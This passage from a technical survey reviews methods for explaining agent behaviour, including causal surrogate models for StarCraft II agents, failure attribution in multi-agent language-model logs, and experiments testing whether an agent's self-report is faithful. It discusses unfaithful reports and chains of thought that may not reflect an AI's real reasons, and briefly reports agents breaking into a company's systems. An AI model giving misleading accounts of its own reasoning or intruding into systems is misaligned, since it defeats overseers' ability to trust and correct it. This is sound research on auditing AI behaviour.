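The claims about AERA grew stronger within a year. In 2022, Rörbeck called the visualiser's explanations of predictions "shallow" and said only that AERA could conceivably explain itself, although it has access to the same data as the visualiser. In 2023, Thórisson, Rörbeck and colleagues described AERA as an implemented system that can autonomously explain its own behaviour and knowledge. *Are Super-Intelligent Machines Coming?*, a web page from the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), which Thórisson directs, also lists explaining among AERA's abilities.

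AERA stores its reasoning steps in a form that people can inspect, and its developers have used them to explain a prediction and a command. Eberding and colleagues wrote the answers about the snake and the stone as illustrations for an imagined agent. None of these published examples shows AERA receiving a question, selecting the relevant entries from its record and composing an answer without a person's help.

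They also don't include any measurement of how often AERA's explanations are correct or whether the explanations help anyone. OpenAERA's list of publications has a category for evaluation and demonstration, but no title in that category refers to a test of AERA's explanations. The 2023 paper is listed under understanding, explanation and reasoning instead.

There is still good reason to trust what the visualiser shows. Its data comes from the process that made the prediction, so unless the logging is faulty, M4 did produce that prediction. This argument does not extend to reports that AERA might one day write itself. AERA would have to choose which entries to mention and how to word them, and either choice could mislead the listener even if every entry in the record was accurate.

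## Explaining a trained policy with a separate causal model

AERA's visualiser can show where a prediction came from because AERA reasons in steps and stores them. Most agents trained by reinforcement learning have no such steps to store. They try actions and receive numerical rewards, and training adjusts their policy so that they collect more reward. The policy is a function, often a neural network, that maps each state to an action, so a log of its decisions would contain states and actions but not the reasons for them.

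Researchers have therefore built a second model of causes and effects in the agent's environment, and used it to answer questions about the agent's actions. This is a surrogate model, because the agent doesn't use it to choose its actions.

### Action influence models

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the action influence model and applied it to an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines or attack, and it earns rewards for destroying enemy units and buildings. Its state has nine variables, such as the number of depots and the size of its army.

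The method has three stages:

1. A person draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects and labels each arrow with an action. For example, the arrows from depots and barracks to army size carry the label "train marines", because depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains marines.
2. While the agent trains, a program learns a structural equation for each variable and each action that affects it. It saves every step of play and fits the equations to this data by regression. After the agent builds a depot, the program updates only the equations for that action.
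3. To explain an action, the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches the rewards.

The chain for building a depot runs from depots to army size to destroyed units and buildings. In a longer chain, the program would keep only the two ends.

The program can also explain why the agent did not do something else. Suppose the agent builds a depot and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The program traces both actions, works out the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, and compares them with the actual state. In the published example, the agent has one depot and would have needed three. The program answers that it is more desirable to build a depot, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

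These chains run forward from an action to its effects, whereas the trace of an observed event runs backward. They can still answer a "why" question, because people who ask why an agent did something usually want to know its purpose, which is an effect the agent was trying to bring about. AERA's plan for the arm also connected a command to a goal, but AERA worked through that chain before issuing the command. The StarCraft program builds its chain from a model that the policy never used, so the chain gives the agent's purpose only if the agent acted to bring about those effects.

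### The StarCraft II study

Madumal and colleagues first checked whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. The program guessed the action whose equation predicted the largest change in its variable, on the assumption that a good agent does whatever has the most impact. With the best of three regression methods, it was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and about 70% to 86% in four other tasks. Accuracy was only 56.9% for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the model could not handle well.

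They then recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them evenly into four groups. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing. Those in every group except the video-only one could also ask why the agent had or had not taken an action, and they received an explanation. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16.

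| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Causal explanations with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Explanations that name a relevant variable, such as "this action is likely to increase the number of depots" | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

The causal explanations led to significantly higher scores than the video alone (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from any other condition. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the scores may overstate how well participants predicted. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for that answer, the means hardly changed. They correspond to 68% correct predictions with causal explanations and 53% with the video alone.

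Participants also rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant-variable ones, on a five-point scale, for being complete, satisfying and sufficiently detailed. Ratings did not differ significantly for how well the explanations helped participants understand the agent, or for any of the four measures of trust (confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed). Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

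The prediction scores are good evidence that causal explanations help people anticipate this agent, but weaker evidence that the explanations gave the agent's reasons. Participants could learn from the explanations how the game works, for instance that depots make a larger army possible, which would help them predict any competent player.

### Actions that make other actions possible

In a follow-up by the same team, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people wrote 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour. The explanations often mentioned a later action that the current one made possible. For example, the agent might build barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. The team called the later action the distal action and trained a neural network to predict it from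 the agent's recent states and actions.

The team also acknowledged that the equations in their earlier method model the environment rather than the policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. To get closer to the policy, they trained a decision tree, a short series of tests on the state, to imitate the agent's choices. The combined method can generate the explanation that the agent is training marines because it has fewer than the optimal 18 units, that training them will enable it to attack, and that its goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

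In all six tasks, the tree predicted the agent's next action better than the equations did. Its accuracy was 97.4% in StarCraft II but only 68.0% for the two-legged walker.

The method then drops any variable in the tree that is not also on the causal chain from the action to the rewards. This removes clutter, but it can also remove the real reason for the action. Suppose a policy had learned to train marines whenever the game clock passed five minutes. The tree might include this test of the clock, but the method would delete it because the clock doesn't help to produce marines. The explanation would then hide the same kind of fault as the horse classifier's reliance on watermarks.

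The team tested the method on 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Each person saw one scenario without explanations, one with the earlier causal explanations and one with distal explanations. Distal explanations led to more correct answers than no explanation in every scenario:

- fighting an opponent: 60% against 38%;
- rescuing a missing unit: 80% against 62%;
- building something together with the agent: 81% against 46%.

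They did significantly better than the earlier causal explanations only in the joint building task, where the earlier ones led to 50% correct answers. In that task, participants had to choose their own next action to help the agent. The difference may be because an explanation that includes the agent's later action also helps a partner prepare for it, though the team left the question to further research.

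### Learning the graph from play

Both methods need a person to draw the graph, which becomes impractical in larger environments. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, had a program learn the graph from recorded play. The program draws an arrow from a current variable to a next-step variable only if the current variable still helps predict the next-step variable once all other current variables and the agent's action are known.

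This condition is necessary because the policy creates correlations. If an agent builds depots mainly late in the game, the clock predicts new depots. Once we know whether the agent has just ordered a depot, the clock doesn't improve the prediction, so the program draws no arrow from the clock to depots. When Yu and colleagues left out this stage and relied on a neural network's attention weights alone, they got explanations in which the number of depots naturally increases with time. In an artificial environment with misleading correlations, the full method correctly identified 99.3% of the true dependencies, compared with 90.0% for attention alone. But someone must first divide the environment into suitable variables.

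Their main example is a small StarCraft II game in which the agent earns 1 point for each marine it produces within 15 minutes. At one point the agent builds supply depots, and the program traces what follows:

| Time | Change |
|---|---|
| At once | depots rise from 7 to 11, money falls from 505 to 330 |
| After 2 steps | barracks rise from 1 to 3, money rises to 465 |
| After 3 steps | barracks rise from 3 to 6, money falls to 430 |
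| After 4 steps | marines rise from 0 to 6 |

The short explanation is that the agent built supply depots because this would raise the number of marines from 0 to 6 after 4 steps, which would bring a reward of 6.

Yu and colleagues read the chain as showing that the agent built depots so that it could build barracks and have enough supplies for marines. But barracks require only one depot, and the agent already had seven, so it did not need more for barracks. The number of depots also limits the number of marines, which could be a reason to build more, but the chain does not show that seven depots were too few for six marines. To find out, we would have to replace the first action with another, simulate the next four steps and see whether the agent still gets its marines, which is how Yu and colleagues define contrastive explanations.

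The learned graph has no arrow from workers to money, although in the game more workers bring in more money. The agent built too few workers during training for the link to show up in the data. The graph therefore omits a real causal link in the game, but it may accurately reflect what the agent had a chance to learn.

In a lunar lander experiment, Yu and colleagues fitted the causal model to 150,000 steps collected with a policy they had already trained. In the resulting graph, no arrow led to the variable for whether the craft had come to rest, and they concluded that resting was not important to the policy. This doesn't follow, because they also say that the data were insufficient for detecting what causes resting. The arrows could be missing even if the policy chose actions to bring the craft to rest on every flight.

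### Explanations that run both ways in time

*Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) describes a method that explains how something came about by following the arrows in a graph backward through earlier time steps. It can also explain behaviour by following the arrows forward to the expected effects. The program then turns the resulting tree of causes or effects into sentences.

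The running example is an invented patient called Hans, whose health is below average. The program compares each cause with the population average and checks whether its effect is positive or negative. Hans is older than average, and age lowers health, so the program puts his age after "because" in the explanation. His nutrition is better than average and improves health, so the program puts it after "despite". His poor health a year earlier is another cause, which the program can explain in turn, going back as many steps as a person sets.

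Dhami and Kersting also applied the method to a simple game in which a character can collect a power-up, defeat an enemy and run to a goal. The graph includes variables for what the character is heading towards, so, unlike an action influence model, it describes the agent's behaviour as well as its environment. The graph also changes with the situation, for example once the power-up is gone. They learned the graphs from 500 recorded games and assumed for the demonstration that the arrows were causal.

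The characters followed scripts rather than a trained policy. This makes them useful for testing, because a researcher can look up the rule behind each move and compare it with the explanation. But the comparison with other explanation methods used Hans's data, not the game, so it doesn't show how well the explanations match an agent's rules. The method also assumes that effects are roughly linear, which is often false for a neural network.

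### The policy may have had another reason

A surrogate model of the environment describes what an action tends to cause, but the policy may have chosen the action for another reason. In an invented StarCraft example, one policy builds a depot when the army is near the size limit set by its depots, and another builds one whenever it has more than 400 units of money. Both policies did well in training because the agent usually had that much money at about the time it needed a depot.

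Whichever policy built a depot, an action influence model gives the same explanation, that it did so to have more depots, a larger army and more destroyed enemies. The model cannot distinguish the policies because it builds the chain from only the graph, the equations and the current state. An agent that picked its actions at random would get the same explanation. The explanation is most misleading when the second policy has plenty of money and more depots than it can use. The policy will still build another depot, and the explanation will make the waste look purposeful.

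Both policies build depots partly because doing so led to rewards during training, so the chain helps to explain how they acquired the habit. It doesn't identify what triggered the habit on a particular occasion, and someone who wants to correct the second policy needs to know about the money.

Another possible answer is to imitate the policy, as the decision tree for distal explanations does. But if money and the need for depots nearly always occur together, a tree that tests either one will predict both policies almost equally well, so high accuracy on ordinary games doesn't show which test the policy uses.

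Yu and colleagues have a better reply: train the policy with the same model that explains it. In the marine game, the policy learned from play that the causal model simulated. The agent learned about as well as with less readable models that use every variable. Sharing the model also ties the explanation more closely to the policy. If the model contained a false link between workers and marines, for example, the policy would have been trained on simulated play in which that link held.

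But the policy is still a separate network that doesn't use the causal model when it acts. Training on the same simulated games could have produced either of the two depot policies. The chain would be a record of the agent's reasoning only if the agent searched the causal model before each action, used the results to choose the action, and logged the search, as a planner can.

### What capable agents must have learned

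A more ambitious reply is that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a model of its world, even if nobody built one into it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. It defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

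- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities do not change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent observes the full state and chooses its actions deterministically.
- The agent accepts many different goals, including sequences of up to n subgoals. For each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

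Anyone who can query such an agent with different goals can then work out each probability from its choices, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal might require a grab to succeed at least seven times out of ten, and the other at most six times. If the agent is competent, its first action shows which goal is more achievable, which gives information about how often grabs succeed. Repeating the choice with different numbers narrows the estimate.

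Suppose a grab succeeds with probability 0.9 and the agent's failure rate is 0.1. The error in the estimated probability is then at most about 0.14 if the agent can handle sequences of 11 subgoals, and at most about 0.04 if it can handle 101. For an event with probability 0.01, the limit with 101 subgoals is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent may therefore have learned almost nothing about rare events, including many of the failures that people want explained.

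The theorem requires long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at next-step goals even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its policy. In their experiments, with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model when the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to the cases named in its title.

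The theorem does not cover every agent. Its proof requires testing an agent on different goals, but the StarCraft agent was trained for one fixed set of rewards and cannot be given other goals.

A world model in this sense also need not be causal in the way an explanation may require. The invented arm's lamp lights whenever the arm releases an object. An agent could plan perfectly if it knew how likely each combination of lamp and hand states was after each command, even if it didn't know whether the lamp causes the hand to empty. Richens and colleagues summarise an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) as showing that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment, such as someone rewiring the lamp. They conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

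Neither result gives a model that people can read. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for many things, from learned simulators to programs that generate video. Yu and colleagues' model has named variables and arrows. Richens and colleagues recover a list of probabilities, which has 2,000 entries for 20 states and 5 actions. This list describes the real environment, not necessarily the agent's own picture of it.

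Richens and colleagues also say they prove only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Both depot policies could belong to agents that "know", in this sense, exactly how depots affect an army. To find out which policy an agent has, we would have to intervene, for example by giving it more money and changing nothing else, and see whether it builds a depot.

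## Tracing a failure to the step that caused it

People can check an explanation of a failed task by correcting the supposed cause and trying again. If they already know the cause, they can count how often a method finds it. This makes causal traces easiest to score on failures, though many published scores rely on weaker evidence than a second attempt.

### Searching for the nearest success

In *Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022), a robot explains a failure by comparing it with the nearest situation in which it would probably have succeeded. The first task is to stack one 5 cm cube on another. Six variables describe each attempt: the upper cube's sideways offset, its front-to-back offset, the height from which it falls, the colours of the two cubes, and whether the upper cube stays on top.

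The method has three stages:

1. A simulator runs 20,000 attempts with random offsets, heights and colours. Because chance sets these values, no hidden common cause can link them to the outcome.
2. A program divides each range of values into intervals and learns a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a table that gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its direct causes. The offsets and the height turn out to affect the outcome, and the colours do not.
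3. After a failure, the program looks at settings one change away from the failed one, then two changes away, and so on. It stops at the first setting with a predicted chance of success above 80% and reports the difference.

In one example, the robot lets go of the cube 1.5 cm off centre and 5 cm up, where the network predicts a 58% chance of success. Lowering the height to between 3.2 and 4.5 cm raises the predicted chance to 91%, so the explanation is that the robot stacked the cube from too high. Moving the cube closer to the centre would also have raised the chance enough, and the program reports the height only because it tried that change first. With a 58% chance of success, the attempt may also have failed through bad luck.

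The second task is to drop a ball into a plate, a bowl or a glass. After 800,000 simulated attempts, the program found that the ball's offsets and the container's size and height affect success directly. It could not determine the direction of four arrows among the container's properties, so the researchers set those directions by hand.

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro then compared the networks with real robots. Two robots made 180 stacking attempts each, and one of them also dropped balls. The agreement between predicted and real success rates was 70% for stacking and 72% for dropping, but these figures don't measure how often the explanations were right. Real cubes began to fall off at lower heights than simulated ones, from around 2 to 3.5 cm, so the "nearest success" in the example might well have failed on a real robot. The paper reports no trial in which a robot made the suggested change and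 tried again.

### Finding the assumption that conflicts

Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026), in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, start from a mismatch between what one system expects and what another does. In their traffic example, a controller tells self-driving vehicles to proceed, but one of them brakes. The program has a simple model of the vehicle as the controller sees it, a more detailed model of the vehicle itself, and a list of assumptions. It follows both models over a fixed number of time steps and uses a logic solver to check whether the expected behaviour is compatible with all the assumptions. Here the solver finds four that cannot hold together:

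- the controller has issued the command to proceed;
- vehicles that receive this command proceed;
- vehicle 1 has detected a pedestrian;
- a vehicle that detects a pedestrian stops.

The program can remove only the vehicle's own assumptions, which are the last two. Removing the assumption that the vehicle detected a pedestrian resolves the contradiction, so the program gives that detection as the explanation. Removing the rule about stopping would also have resolved it, so the explanation depends on how the program ranks the assumptions. Alkhiyami and colleagues call the removed assumption "violated", although the vehicle did detect someone and it was the controller's expectation that was wrong.

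Unlike abduction, which adds an assumption, this method removes one, so it can only find causes already on its list. Alkhiyami and colleagues report correct explanations in all their tests, but they built the mismatches themselves. The solver took 0.22 seconds for a wind turbine model with 10 states and 72 seconds for one with 31 states and a longer run. They consider this too slow to use during operation and plan to prepare explanations for expected problems in advance.

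### The decisive error

Engineers rarely have such models for a team of language-model agents. Each agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next message or action, such as a web search. A log records the steps in order. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that these agents can instead continue after a bad decision whose effects appear only many steps later.

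Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the step that someone debugging the team should look for. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t, keep everything before it, replace it with a correct action and let the later steps adapt. If Z changes from 1 to 0, the mistake is a decisive error. When several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts:

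t* = min { t : Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0 }.

This is the but-for test with a rule for choosing among the steps that pass it. In the following invented log, a team must calculate what two adults and three children will pay at a museum. The current prices are €12 per adult and €6 per child, so the right answer is €42.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting it save the run? |
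|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | asks for the adult and child prices | no mistake |
| 2 | Searcher | mistypes the museum's web address and gets an error page | no |
| 3 | Searcher | corrects the address and finds two price lists | no mistake |
| 4 | Searcher | opens last year's list and reports €10 and €5 | yes |
| 5 | Calculator | works out 2 × 10 + 3 × 5 = 35 | no mistake |
| 6 | Checker | approves the total without checking the date of the prices | yes |
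| 7 | Planner | tells the writer to answer | no mistake |
| 8 | Writer | rounds the total to "about €40" | no |

The first visible error is in step 2, but the searcher recovers from it at once. The last error is in step 8, and without it the answer would have been €35, which is still wrong. Correcting either step 4 or step 6 would have made the run succeed, and step 4 is the decisive error because it came first. An engineer might still prefer to improve the checker, which could catch other mistakes.

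A backward trace from the wrong answer leads from the writer to the calculator's total and then to the searcher's prices. It leaves out step 2, because no later step used the error page. *AgentTrace* describes a program that builds a causal graph from the log, traces back from the visible error and ranks the candidates without using a language model. *TRACE* (2026) instead prompts a language model to go through the run in reverse. Either way, the trace only narrows the search. Steps 4, 5 and 8 are all on the chain, so we still have to consider whether correcting each one would have fixed the answer.

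The result also depends on what counts as a correct action. If the writer could answer "€42" in step 8, the run would also succeed. A fair correction uses only what the writer knew, which gives €35. *HPFA* (2026) looks for the earliest step that could be replaced to make the run succeed. By that standard, step 1 might be the root cause, because the planner could have added a reminder to check the date of the prices. *CausalFlow* (2026) makes this outcome less likely by asking for corrections that change the original step as little as possible.

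### How often language models find it

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs in a dataset called Who&When. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the team of agents, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

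GPT-4o then looked for the errors in three ways. In the all-at-once method, it read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it read from the beginning and stopped at the first step it judged to be a mistake. In binary search, it chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step was left. The table averages the results with and without access to the task's correct answer.

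| Method | Agent (assembled teams) | Step (assembled teams) | Agent (Magentic-One) | Step (Magentic-One) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| All at once | 53% | 13% | 54% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| Binary search | 37% | 20% | 44% | 7% |

The headline figures, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, come from two different methods. Reading the whole log works best for finding the agent, but on the assembled teams it is worse than guessing at finding the step. In the museum log, a judge that blamed step 2 would name the right agent but the wrong step, which may be one reason for the gap. The step-by-step method is especially likely to make this mistake because it stops at the first error it finds.

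On the longest logs, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure. But they all correctly identified which Magentic-One agent made decisive errors most often. An engineer could therefore use them to learn which agent to improve, even though their answers are too unreliable to explain any single failure.

### Imagining the correction

In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompt a language model to reason about causes before it identifies the step that caused a failure. The model first infers a hidden reason for a suspicious step, such as a false belief. It then says what the agent should have done, simulates the next three to five turns and predicts whether the task would have succeeded. For the museum log, the model might infer that the searcher assumed the first list was current, say that the searcher should have opened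 the other list, and predict a total of €42.

With the open model gpt-oss-120b, this method found the decisive step in 47.5% of the assembled teams' runs, compared with 16.7% for the all-at-once method. For Magentic-One, the figures were 29.3% and 12.1%. Leaving out the prediction lowered accuracy by 7 points on the assembled teams' runs and 12 points on Magentic-One's. Leaving out the hidden reason lowered it by 6 and 9 points, respectively.

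The step numbers in the log, a much simpler feature, made a larger difference. Without them, accuracy on the assembled teams fell to 17.8%, barely above the all-at-once method. The paper gives no score for the all-at-once prompt with the same numbering, so much of the gain may come from the numbers. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise finds that success depends on both the model and how the log is presented.

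A second table in the paper gives lower figures, 43.8% and 23.1%, for what appears to be the same final version of the prompt. Weng and colleagues state that an AI system called DeepScientist did about 95% of the work, and they advise readers to evaluate the findings critically.

An imagined correction is weaker evidence than a rerun because the model has to make up how the world would respond. For example, it may assume that the searcher could read the current price list when the list is a scanned image it can't read. A rerun would reveal this. The model also imagines at most five turns, although a long run may have a hundred left. And since the same model picks the suspected step and judges whether correcting it would have helped, it can easily confirm a wrong suspicion.

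The labels in Who&When have a similar weakness. The experts studied the logs and visited the web pages that the agents had used, but they did not rerun the teams with corrected steps. A score of 47.5% therefore measures agreement with the experts' judgment of what would have happened. A later dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the dataset's creators replayed the beginning of successful runs and then inserted an error, so they knew where the failure started. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make themselves.

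### Results from 2026

*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the 126 runs by assembled teams. In a single pass, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.516 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0.373. The paper reports one score per model instead of separate scores for agents and steps, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. When the models were told to keep challenging their answer and looking for new evidence, their scores fell to 0.437 and 0.349. They had already read nearly everything in these short logs, and the extra prompting often led them to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

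The same prompting helped with long logs. Raj and colleagues collected 50 failures with a median length of 286,000 tokens (words or parts of words), in which people had labelled the kind of error that first mattered. Over four rounds, Opus 4.8's score for naming the kind of error rose from 0.471 to 0.608. Locating the earliest harmful error was harder, and the best result on 33 logs from research agents was 24%. *VERSE* (2026), which checks diagnoses of coding agents by rerunning them, also found that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step.

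Real investigations can involve even more material. After agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files. Raj and colleagues note that each time investigators went through the record, they found evidence they had missed before. They also warn that many companies hide their models' reasoning, so the log may not contain the step where the error actually occurred.

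### What randomness does to a rerun

Some methods test a correction by running the team again. *DoVer* (2025) edits a message or plan and continues from there, while CausalFlow replaces one step and reruns all the later ones. Both need a way to restore the team to an earlier state, and the DoVer researchers had to do considerable engineering to add one to existing systems.

A rerun can turn out differently even if nobody changes anything, because language models often generate text partly at random. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models vary even with this randomness set to zero, because the server handles requests in batches of different sizes, which affects how it rounds numbers. A corrected run may therefore succeed by luck, or fail even though the correction was right.

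Suppose the team would succeed in 20% of reruns without any useful correction. CausalFlow counts a step as a cause if at least one of several replacements leads to success. With five useless replacements, the probability that at least one succeeds by luck is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. VERSE accepts a repair only if a second rerun also succeeds, which reduces the probability of accepting a single useless repair from 20% to 0.2², or 4%.

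Early steps are especially likely to be blamed by accident. If we correct the web address in step 2 of the museum log and rerun everything after it, the searcher has to choose a price list again and may pick the right one. If it does, the run succeeds, and step 2 looks like the decisive error because it is the earliest step to pass the test.

The remedy is to rerun from the same point with the original action as well. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* describes a method called ReplayRCA that uses such reruns as placebos. The effect of correcting step t is then

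effect = P(success | do(corrected action at t)) − P(success | do(original action at t)),

with everything before t unchanged. For step 2, both probabilities should be about the same, so the effect is close to zero. For step 4, suppose that 14 of 20 reruns succeed with the correction and 6 of 20 without it, because the checker sometimes notices the date. The estimated effect is 0.40, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.28 either way. This supports the claim that the wrong price list made failure more likely, but it can't establish that the correction would have saved the original run.

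More reruns reduce the margin of error, but *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that averaging generally can't remove a systematic shift. If the museum has since deleted last year's prices from its website, for example, no rerun will reproduce the original mistake. Causal Agent Replay therefore measures how often a replay repeats the recorded actions. In its tests, a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed repeated them exactly.

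Testing all eight steps of the museum log with 40 reruns each would take 320 reruns. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes a program that predicts which events would turn out to have a large effect in a replay, so engineers can test those first. On kinds of runs it had not seen before, its top five predictions included 93% of these events on average. The program learned to predict replays with fixed outcomes, and the paper leaves replays with randomness to future work.

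## Testing whether a report matches the decision process

An evaluator can test a claim about why a task failed by correcting the supposed cause and running the task again. A similar experiment can test an agent's report about its own reasons, but the evaluator must first decide what the report should achieve. A report can be true of the world, convincing to readers, or faithful to how the agent made its decision, and none of these qualities guarantees the others.

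The arm moved its hand from 25 to 0 to reset a drifting sensor. If it reported that it was fetching the sphere at 0, the report would be unfaithful. The sphere was at 0, though, and anyone who knows that the arm delivers spheres would find the report convincing. Asking readers how satisfied they are with a report, as the StarCraft II study did, measures only whether it convinces them.

Rörbeck holds that people must be able to validate a good explanation by experiment. His example of the locked door tests a claim about the world. To test a claim about an agent's reasons, the experimenter has to examine the agent, and can do so in five ways, listed roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

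1. Compare the report with the inference record.
2. Rerun the decision without the cause that the report cites.
3. Rerun it after changing a factor that the report does not mention.
4. Ask readers to predict from the report what the agent will do in new cases.
5. Change the internal state that the report names and see whether the action changes.

The order is only rough, since a check against a reliable record can be worth more than a badly designed rerun.

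### Three tests on the arm

The arm's log links the move to the plan for resetting the sensor, so the report about fetching the sphere fails the first test. Unless the log has a gap, a failure means that the report names a step the agent did not take in reaching this command. A pass means that the agent took the steps in the report, but some steps may have made no difference, because the agent may have logged a belief and would have acted the same way without it. The test is also less reliable if a separate routine writes the log after the decision, because the report and the log may then agree and both be wrong.

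To rerun a decision, the experimenter restores the arm, the objects and the agent's memory to their state before the move, changes one thing and lets the agent choose again. Rörbeck describes a program called Debrief that explained the actions of simulated SOAR agents in this way. He objects that an agent should be able to explain itself while it is still working. The objection is reasonable for a method of producing explanations, but it doesn't apply to checking them afterwards.

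The table shows what the agent would do first in six versions of the situation. The hand starts at 25 in all six, and the first row shows what actually happened.

| Sensor | Goal of delivering the sphere | Sphere at | First move | Plan behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drifting | yes | 0 | −25 | reset |
| drifting | no | 0 | −25 | reset |
| working | yes | 0 | −25 | delivery |
| working | no | 0 | none | none |
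| drifting | yes | 10 | −25 | reset |
| working | yes | 10 | −15 | delivery |

To test the report that the agent moved to fetch the sphere, the experimenter deletes the delivery goal. The hand still moves by −25, so the report fails the test. The faithful report, that the agent moved to reset the sensor, would also fail, because if the experimenter repaired the sensor, the delivery plan would cause the same move instead.

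Removing the backup from both runs doesn't solve the problem, because either report then passes. Without the delivery goal, the hand moves if the sensor drifts but not if it works. With a working sensor, the hand moves if the agent has the delivery goal but not otherwise. A pass shows that the action depended on the cited cause in that situation, and a failure shows that it didn't, but neither proves which reason the agent acted on.

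A report can also pass the test because of a side effect of the change. Suppose the report cites the camera's reading of the sphere's position as the reason the hand moved. The experimenter covers the lens, and the hand stays still, but only because a safety rule stops the arm whenever the camera has no image. The reading may have had nothing to do with the original move.

The report about fetching the sphere does not mention the sensor. With the sphere at 0, repairing the sensor leaves the move at −25, so the unfaithful report passes the test. With the sphere at 10, the same repair changes the move from −25 to −15, which shows that the report omits something that affects what the agent does. The test works only when the two plans produce different moves, so one such case is more useful than many reruns of the original one.

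Passing this test shows only that the factor the experimenter changed didn't affect the decision in the situation tested. A failure shows that the omitted factor matters, provided that repeating the original case gives the same result. A failure doesn't always discredit the report, because every report omits some factors that matter, such as the power supply. The omission is misleading if knowing about the factor would have changed how the reader judged the decision.

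### Predictions and internal states

An experimenter can use readers to test a report over many cases at once. One group sees the report and another doesn't, and both predict what the arm will do when, for example, the sphere is at 10. If the sensor is drifting, readers who believe the report about fetching the sphere will get this case wrong.

If the report improves readers' predictions, it contains useful information about behaviour, but not necessarily about the decision process. Readers can predict perfectly from an unfaithful report as long as the sphere is always at 0. In the StarCraft II study, readers may have learned how the game works rather than how the agent chose. It would be better to give the second group a different agent's report on the same task, because any advantage over that group could not come from general facts about the task. If the report doesn't improve predictions,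 it may still be faithful, because readers may have misunderstood it.

The most direct test is to edit the state that the report names. In AERA, a subgoal is an explicit item that an experimenter could change. Suppose the agent reports that it moved because it wanted the hand at 0. The experimenter changes this subgoal to 5 before the agent works out the command, so the backward guard gives 5 − 25 = −20. If the hand moves by −20, the subgoal helped produce the command. If it still moves by −25, either the subgoal did not affect the command or the agent has another copy that the edit missed.

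Passing the test confirms only this step. Both plans include the subgoal of having the hand at 0, so the edit doesn't show whether the agent wanted the sphere or a working sensor. To find out, the experimenter would have to edit the goals higher up the chain. An edit can also put the agent into a state it would never reach on its own, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

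### When the report is generated text

A language model has no inference record to consult. It produces an explanation the same way it produces an answer, by generating one piece of text after another. Developers train some language models, called reasoning models, to write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model takes it as input while it continues writing. But nothing ensures that the chain of thought lists the factors that determined the answer.

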